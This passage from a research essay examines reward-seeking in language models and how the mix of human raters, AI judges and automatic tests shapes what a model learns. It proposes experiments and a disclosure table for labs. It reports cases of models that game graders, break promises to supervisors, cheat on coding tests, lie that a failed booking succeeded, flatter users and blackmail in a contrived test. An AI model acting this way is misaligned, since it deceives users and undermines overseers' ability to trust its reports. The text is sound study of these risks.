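A model could also learn a more general strategy: work out what the grader rewards, then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that separated the two:

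1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behavior and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each copy showed the behavior.

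gap = rate when the grader prefers the behavior − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

Most of the behaviors were coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents had to include a second party because, in early tests, a model that learned one party's preference often assumed others shared it. The model could then follow the grader's preference because it believed users wanted the same thing.

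Højmark and colleagues studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those choices should have changed by a similar amount.

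To test honesty, another experiment had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the roles are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early version did. More training had made the model's honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a second test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Changing its beliefs again had a small effect on the early version and a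 large effect on the late version.

The method also gave a plausible result on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The grader in the documents was an automatic one for code, so the study does not show that o3 learned to exploit human raters. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they tested o3 on coding and the falsified reports, not on ordinary chat. They also note that the rise comes from a single run and mostly from short, simple tasks.

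*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December, was a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model. It applied the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. The effect may depend on the model or on the amount of training. The documents may also not have worked well on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Either way, it is too early to assume that every model trained on automatic checks becomes more reward-seeking.

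### How variety in training could matter

*Physics of RL*, an article about a toy mathematical model, puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If training is split evenly between two environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in half of the training. With 100 environments, the same trick can earn reward in only 1% of it, while working out what the grader scores highly could earn reward in all 100.

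In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

The o3 study doesn't test this hypothesis, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It could help with such a test. If the hypothesis is right, it could also apply to a lab that mixes human-trained reward models, AI judges and tests. A trick that fools only one of them would work less often, while a model that first identified its grader could score well with all three.

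### Weaknesses that people and AI judges share

The clearest weakness of human raters is haste. A person can't read a long passage in three minutes, while an AI judge can usually read all of it. An AI judge is similarly limited when it lacks tools or evidence, but a developer can fix that by giving it a Python interpreter, which costs much less than paying every rater for another 15 minutes.

People who rate replies to their own questions also have a personal stake. Someone who asks about a business idea may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give the reply a thumbs-up for that reason. An AI judge reading the same conversation has no such stake, but it may still favor flattery if it was trained on human labels that did, or if its instructions are to predict the user's rating, much as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study did.

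Other weaknesses appear on both sides, although the evidence comes from different tasks.

| Weakness | Evidence for people or human-trained reward models | Evidence for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting unsupported claims | Evaluators accepted more wrong answers backed by invented evidence (Wen and colleagues) | Training rewarded claims of compliance (Liu and Wang) and unproven findings (Rosu and Wang) |
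| Favoring length or style | Reward models can overfit to length and formatting | Microsoft AI's rubric judges pushed its model toward longer, more styled answers |
| Checking too little | Evaluators wrote only a few simple tests | Judges that only read an answer can miss a broken word limit |
| Rewarding flattery | Users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy | Models manipulated simulated users |

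Automatic checks ignore persuasion, but they can also check too little, as the two-test reward in the programming experiment did.

As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisier and AI labels are more biased. This difference matters less during reinforcement learning, because a reward model trained on human labels also applies its errors consistently to every answer it scores.

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on human judgments and another on an AI judge's, then counted the wrong answers each grader accepted. Google's comparison of human and AI labels came closest, but it measured which answers people preferred, not whether they were fooled. Timed readers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, and Yu and colleagues' judge was 95.0% accurate, but these figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to determine which grader is harder to exploit.

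Wen and colleagues' reading task would suit a direct comparison of human and AI graders because it has an answer key. Researchers could train one copy of a model against each kind of grader, then show both copies' wrong answers to timed human readers and to the AI judge. If the same arguments fooled both the readers and the judge, a lab could not remove that weakness by replacing one kind of grader with the other.

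## Applying laboratory results when the production mix is unknown

Even a clean laboratory comparison of human and AI graders would not let researchers estimate how often deployed models exploit human raters, because researchers would not know how much those models' rewards depend on human judgments. An experiment in which people supply all of the reward can demonstrate a real danger but give an inaccurate estimate of its size in a model that learns mostly from tests and AI judges.

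### A simple transfer model

Suppose a study trains a model wholly on human feedback, and people then accept 20 percentage points more of its wrong answers than before. (The increase in Wen and colleagues' reading task was about 24 points.) Call this effect d. Let h be the human influence share in production, the fraction of the differences in reward that human judgments account for. Let c be the effect that would arise if AI graders supplied all of the reward. The simplest estimate is a weighted average:

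production effect = hd + (1 − h)c

The table shows the result in points for d = 20. All the values are invented.

| Effect through AI graders (c) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 29 | 27 | 24 |

If AI graders cause no such effect, the production effect is 2 to 12 points, depending on the human share h. If they are as easy to exploit as people, it is 20 points whatever h is. If they are easier to exploit, a larger human share makes the model less misleading. So h alone isn't enough to estimate the effect, or even to tell whether more human feedback would increase or reduce it.

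Outsiders can learn c more easily than h. If a researcher knows only that h is between 0.1 and 0.6 and c is between 0 and 20, the production effect could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. Learning from a lab that h is 0.3 would narrow the range to 6 to 20, while an experiment showing that c is 10 would narrow it to 11 to 16 without any disclosure from a lab. However, c depends on which AI graders a lab uses, and it also has to cover automatic checks because the formula has only two terms. If automatic checks supply half of the nonhuman influence and cause no effect, an AI grader that causes a 20-point effect by itself gives a c of only 10.

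The value of d may not carry over either. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users who rate their own conversations and paid raters who chat with the model before rating it both reveal a lot about themselves. A study of such conversations would probably overstate d for a lab whose raters compare answers to other people's prompts.

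### Does a small human share make the problem small?

If h is small, there is a reasonable case for treating rater exploitation as a minor concern. Tests and AI judges would account for most of the differences in reward, and flattery doesn't help a program pass its tests. Many AI labels can also dilute the effect of a few human labels. Suppose the invented lab's 200,000 human comparisons favor the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, while its 2,000,000 AI labels favor each answer equally often. The flattering answer then wins 50.9% of the pooled comparisons, which is a score gap of 0.04 in the Bradley-Terry formula, compared with 0.41 for the human labels alone.

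Even a few human labels may be a concern, because a lab can use them to set the standard for everything else. If the lab uses the same human labels to correct the AI judge, as in Xia and colleagues' method, the corrected figure is 60%, the rate at which people favor the flattering answer. The result then contains the raters' full bias even though they supplied only 9% of the labels, and on average it would be the same if they had supplied 1%.

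Human judgments can also spread through tuned judges, rubrics and tie-breaking rules. They can affect rewards without being used as training labels. For example, Microsoft AI evaluates its reward models partly on training rollouts that its annotators rated. If the annotators mistake a bad answer for a good one, a reward model that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

A low average human share can also hide a high share in one kind of task. Suppose conversation makes up 15% of training and has a human share of 0.6, while everything else has a share of 0.01. The overall share is then about 0.1, which implies an effect of 2 points if d = 20 and c = 0, but the effect in conversation, including requests for personal advice, would be 12 points.

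The case for concern is more convincing as a warning about what can happen than as a description of what labs do. Published recipes use human labels to break ties and guide AI judges. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the raters' weakness remains when their labels reach a model only through a tuned judge.

### When a weighted average fails

The transfer model assumes that each grader's effect is proportional to its influence. This assumption fails when one grader acts as a gate. Suppose raters like false reassurance, but a fact-checking judge gives every false answer the minimum reward. The raters' preference could then have almost no effect, even if the human share were 60%. If the judge missed one kind of false claim, the preference would have its full effect on claims of that kind.

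A small human share may also delay an exploit without limiting how common it becomes. Suppose a flattering habit starts in 1% of rollouts, and training on human feedback alone raises its log-odds at a steady rate, so that the habit reaches 50% after 100 steps. If other graders dilute that pressure to a tenth, the habit reaches 1.6% after 100 steps but still reaches 50% after 1,000. Microsoft AI reports reinforcement learning runs of thousands of steps. But a modest penalty from another grader could cancel such weak pressure.

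Real training runs can jump in this way. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, changing a wrong suggestion in the prompt had almost no effect on the trained model's answers when the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time. When they were right 50% of the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two in three did. At each of these three higher rates, an average over the three runs would describe none of them well.

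Williams and colleagues tested dilution more directly, though with simulated users. They trained a Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who wanted encouragement for harmful desires, such as drug use or theft. They then mixed in two standard safety datasets, but the harmful behavior did not fall by much, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. A simple average would have predicted a large drop, although a dataset's share of the training data is not the same as its share of influence on the model.

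The average can also fail because a model may behave differently for different graders. A forum post, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, argues that when developers alternate between training objectives, the outcome depends partly on whether the model can distinguish the training environments. One possible outcome is a "conditional policy", a separate way of behaving for each environment. Such a model could flatter people in the kinds of conversation that a human-trained reward model scores and work honestly on code. Users would then get the full effect d in conversation even if h were 0.1 overall. The argument is theoretical, but it is more plausible given Højmark and colleagues' finding that later versions of o3 acted more on what they believed the grader wanted.

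Adding a grader can push a model toward bad behavior that the grader misses. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. A researcher who counted only false claims would conclude that the extra grader had solved the problem.

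### What behavior reveals about the mix

Researchers might hope to work out a lab's mix from how its model behaves. Flattery looks like an obvious clue to human feedback, but it is a weak one. Suppose it appears in 80% of models trained mainly on human feedback and 60% of models trained mainly on AI feedback. These figures are invented. A researcher who starts with even odds and then sees flattery should be:

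0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57% confident

that the model learned mainly from people. Seeing no flattery would be a little more informative, since it would lower the figure from 50% to 33%. The researcher would need 11 independent clues as strong as the flattery to reach 95% confidence, and a model's habits are rarely independent of one another.

The high rate for AI-trained models is plausible. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, nine training runs used suggestions that were right at least half the time. Five of those runs produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and those models received no human feedback during that training.

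Standard tests may also miss the behavior. Williams and colleagues found that even their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the simulated users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. An AI judge could recognize the more obvious cases when given prompts like those used in training, but outsiders don't have a closed lab's training prompts.

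Some habits may come from earlier stages of training, not from the current rewards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it holds for other model families.

The supervised examples often come from a teacher model, which can pass on its habits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated several odd traits in a version of Gemini without reinforcement learning, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues,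 2025) showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's fondness for owls from number sequences the teacher wrote. A model's flattery could therefore reflect the preferences of an earlier teacher's raters rather than the model's own rewards.

Access to the preference data would help, but less than one might expect. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to turn a set of choices into written principles:

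1. A language model proposes principles that would explain a sample of the choices.
2. The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. They test the principles on the data and drop those that perform badly.

They judge the final list by how often a language model that follows it makes the same choices as the original labelers.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three public datasets. The recovered principles reproduced about 65% of choices that weren't used to derive them, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the original choices probably explains part of the shortfall. But quite different lists of principles could be equally accurate, and a list often didn't determine which option to choose. Having a language model apply a list gave the same result as giving each principle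 one vote in only 73% of cases. Refining the principles raised this agreement to 78%, but raised the language model's accuracy by only a percentage point.

Even a researcher with a lab's whole dataset could therefore arrive at several plausible accounts of what its labelers wanted. The researcher couldn't tell from those accounts whether the labelers were people, because an AI judge and a human rater who follow the same guidelines should produce similar patterns.

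A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may also hold traces of its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in these activations. Comparing activations from before and after fine-tuning, on just the first few tokens of random text, can reveal the subject. The comparison requires access to both versions of the model, so outsiders can't make it for closed models. Production training also covers far more subjects, which probably makes the traces harder to interpret.

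A better clue would be a mistake that people reward and AI judges don't. If such a mistake appeared in 60% of human-trained models and 3% of AI-trained ones, seeing it in a model would raise the probability that the model was human-trained from 50% to about 95%. One candidate is misstating details from deep inside long documents, since hurried human raters seldom check those details and an AI judge can do so easily. Researchers would first have to test the idea on models whose training mix they know.

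### Studies that vary the mix

Researchers could design experiments to cover a range of mixes, so that the results would apply to whatever mix a lab turns out to use. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a convenient starting point with its example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Researchers could train small models on a reward like this, with an AI judge as a third source, and change the weights until the human-trained reward model's influence share is 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100%. They would need to log every score, because the shares can drift during training.

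The two extreme conditions would test the transfer model. Suppose the effect is 20 points with only the human-trained reward model and 6 points without it. The weighted average predicts 10.2 points at a 30% human share. A result near 10 would suggest that researchers can scale laboratory findings by the human share. A result of 18 would mean that a modest human share causes most of the harm.

Another experiment could keep the human labels fixed and vary how they enter training. The same 10,000 comparisons could:

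- join a much larger pool of AI labels
- train a separate reward model that only breaks ties
- tune an AI judge
- correct the AI labels for bias

To trace the labels' effect, researchers could plant a harmless preference in them, such as favoring answers that end with a question, and count how often each finished model ends its answers that way. If the habit rose sharply when the labels were used to tune a judge but barely rose when they were pooled, how the labels are used would matter more than how many there are. A simple stylistic habit may spread more easily than an ability to mislead people, so researchers should repeat the most revealing conditions with real raters and questions that have known answers.

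Each condition needs more runs than such studies usually include. If an exploit takes over in a third of runs, a study with three runs has a 30% chance of missing it. With eight runs, the chance falls to 4%.

Two easy additions would test the other ways the average can fail. In half of the runs, researchers could state in the prompt which grader will score the answer, to see whether the model adapts to that grader. They could also use each finished model to teach a new one, without rewards, and check whether the new model also uses the exploit. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help identify which grader caused any change.

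### A minimal disclosure

Labs could make these experiments far more useful by publishing just a short table for each new model, without revealing their training recipes. Here is an invented example.

| | Conversation | Safety | Coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence share | 25–50% | 5–25% | Under 5% |
| Main role of human labels | Train a reward model | Tune an AI judge | Break ties |
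| Human labels audited for AI use | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Audited labels that AI wrote | 4% | 3% | 12% |

The ranges are wide but still informative. If d is 20 and c is 5, a human share of 25–50% implies an effect of 8.75 to 12.5 points in conversation. If the share were completely unknown, the effect could be anywhere from 5 to 20 points. A lab that can't calculate influence shares could report scoring shares instead and label them as such. The row on roles should list every important use of human judgment, including rubrics and checks on reward models.

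The audit figures matter because contractors sometimes use chatbots to do their work. A lab has to report both how many labels it audited and what it found, or the labs that audit most thoroughly will seem to have the worst data. It should also explain its method, since AI detectors are unreliable. It could, for example, have raters repeat a sample of comparisons under supervision and see whether their choices change.

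Existing disclosure laws don't require any of this, so labs would have to volunteer it or legislators would have to mandate it. The main commercial risk is that competitors could learn about replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and reporting wide ranges would limit what they learn. A lab that cut its human share from 45% to 30% would report the same range both times, though a cut from 30% to 3% would be visible. A six-month delay would protect the lab further, but recipes change so quickly that researchers might then be studying a mix the lab had already abandoned.

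Microsoft AI described what its human labels were used for but not how many there were, and it presents its openness as a contribution to transparent AI research. The example suggests that a commercial developer can disclose how it uses human labels without unacceptable harm to its business. However, a company releasing its first reasoning model may gain more from publicity and lose less from imitation than a market leader would.

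A lab that will publish only one row should publish the one on roles. Disclosing roles reveals less than disclosing numbers, and outside researchers need the roles to reproduce the right experiment. If researchers know that a lab uses human labels to tune a judge, for example, they can build a similar judge and test a range of shares of human and AI feedback themselves.
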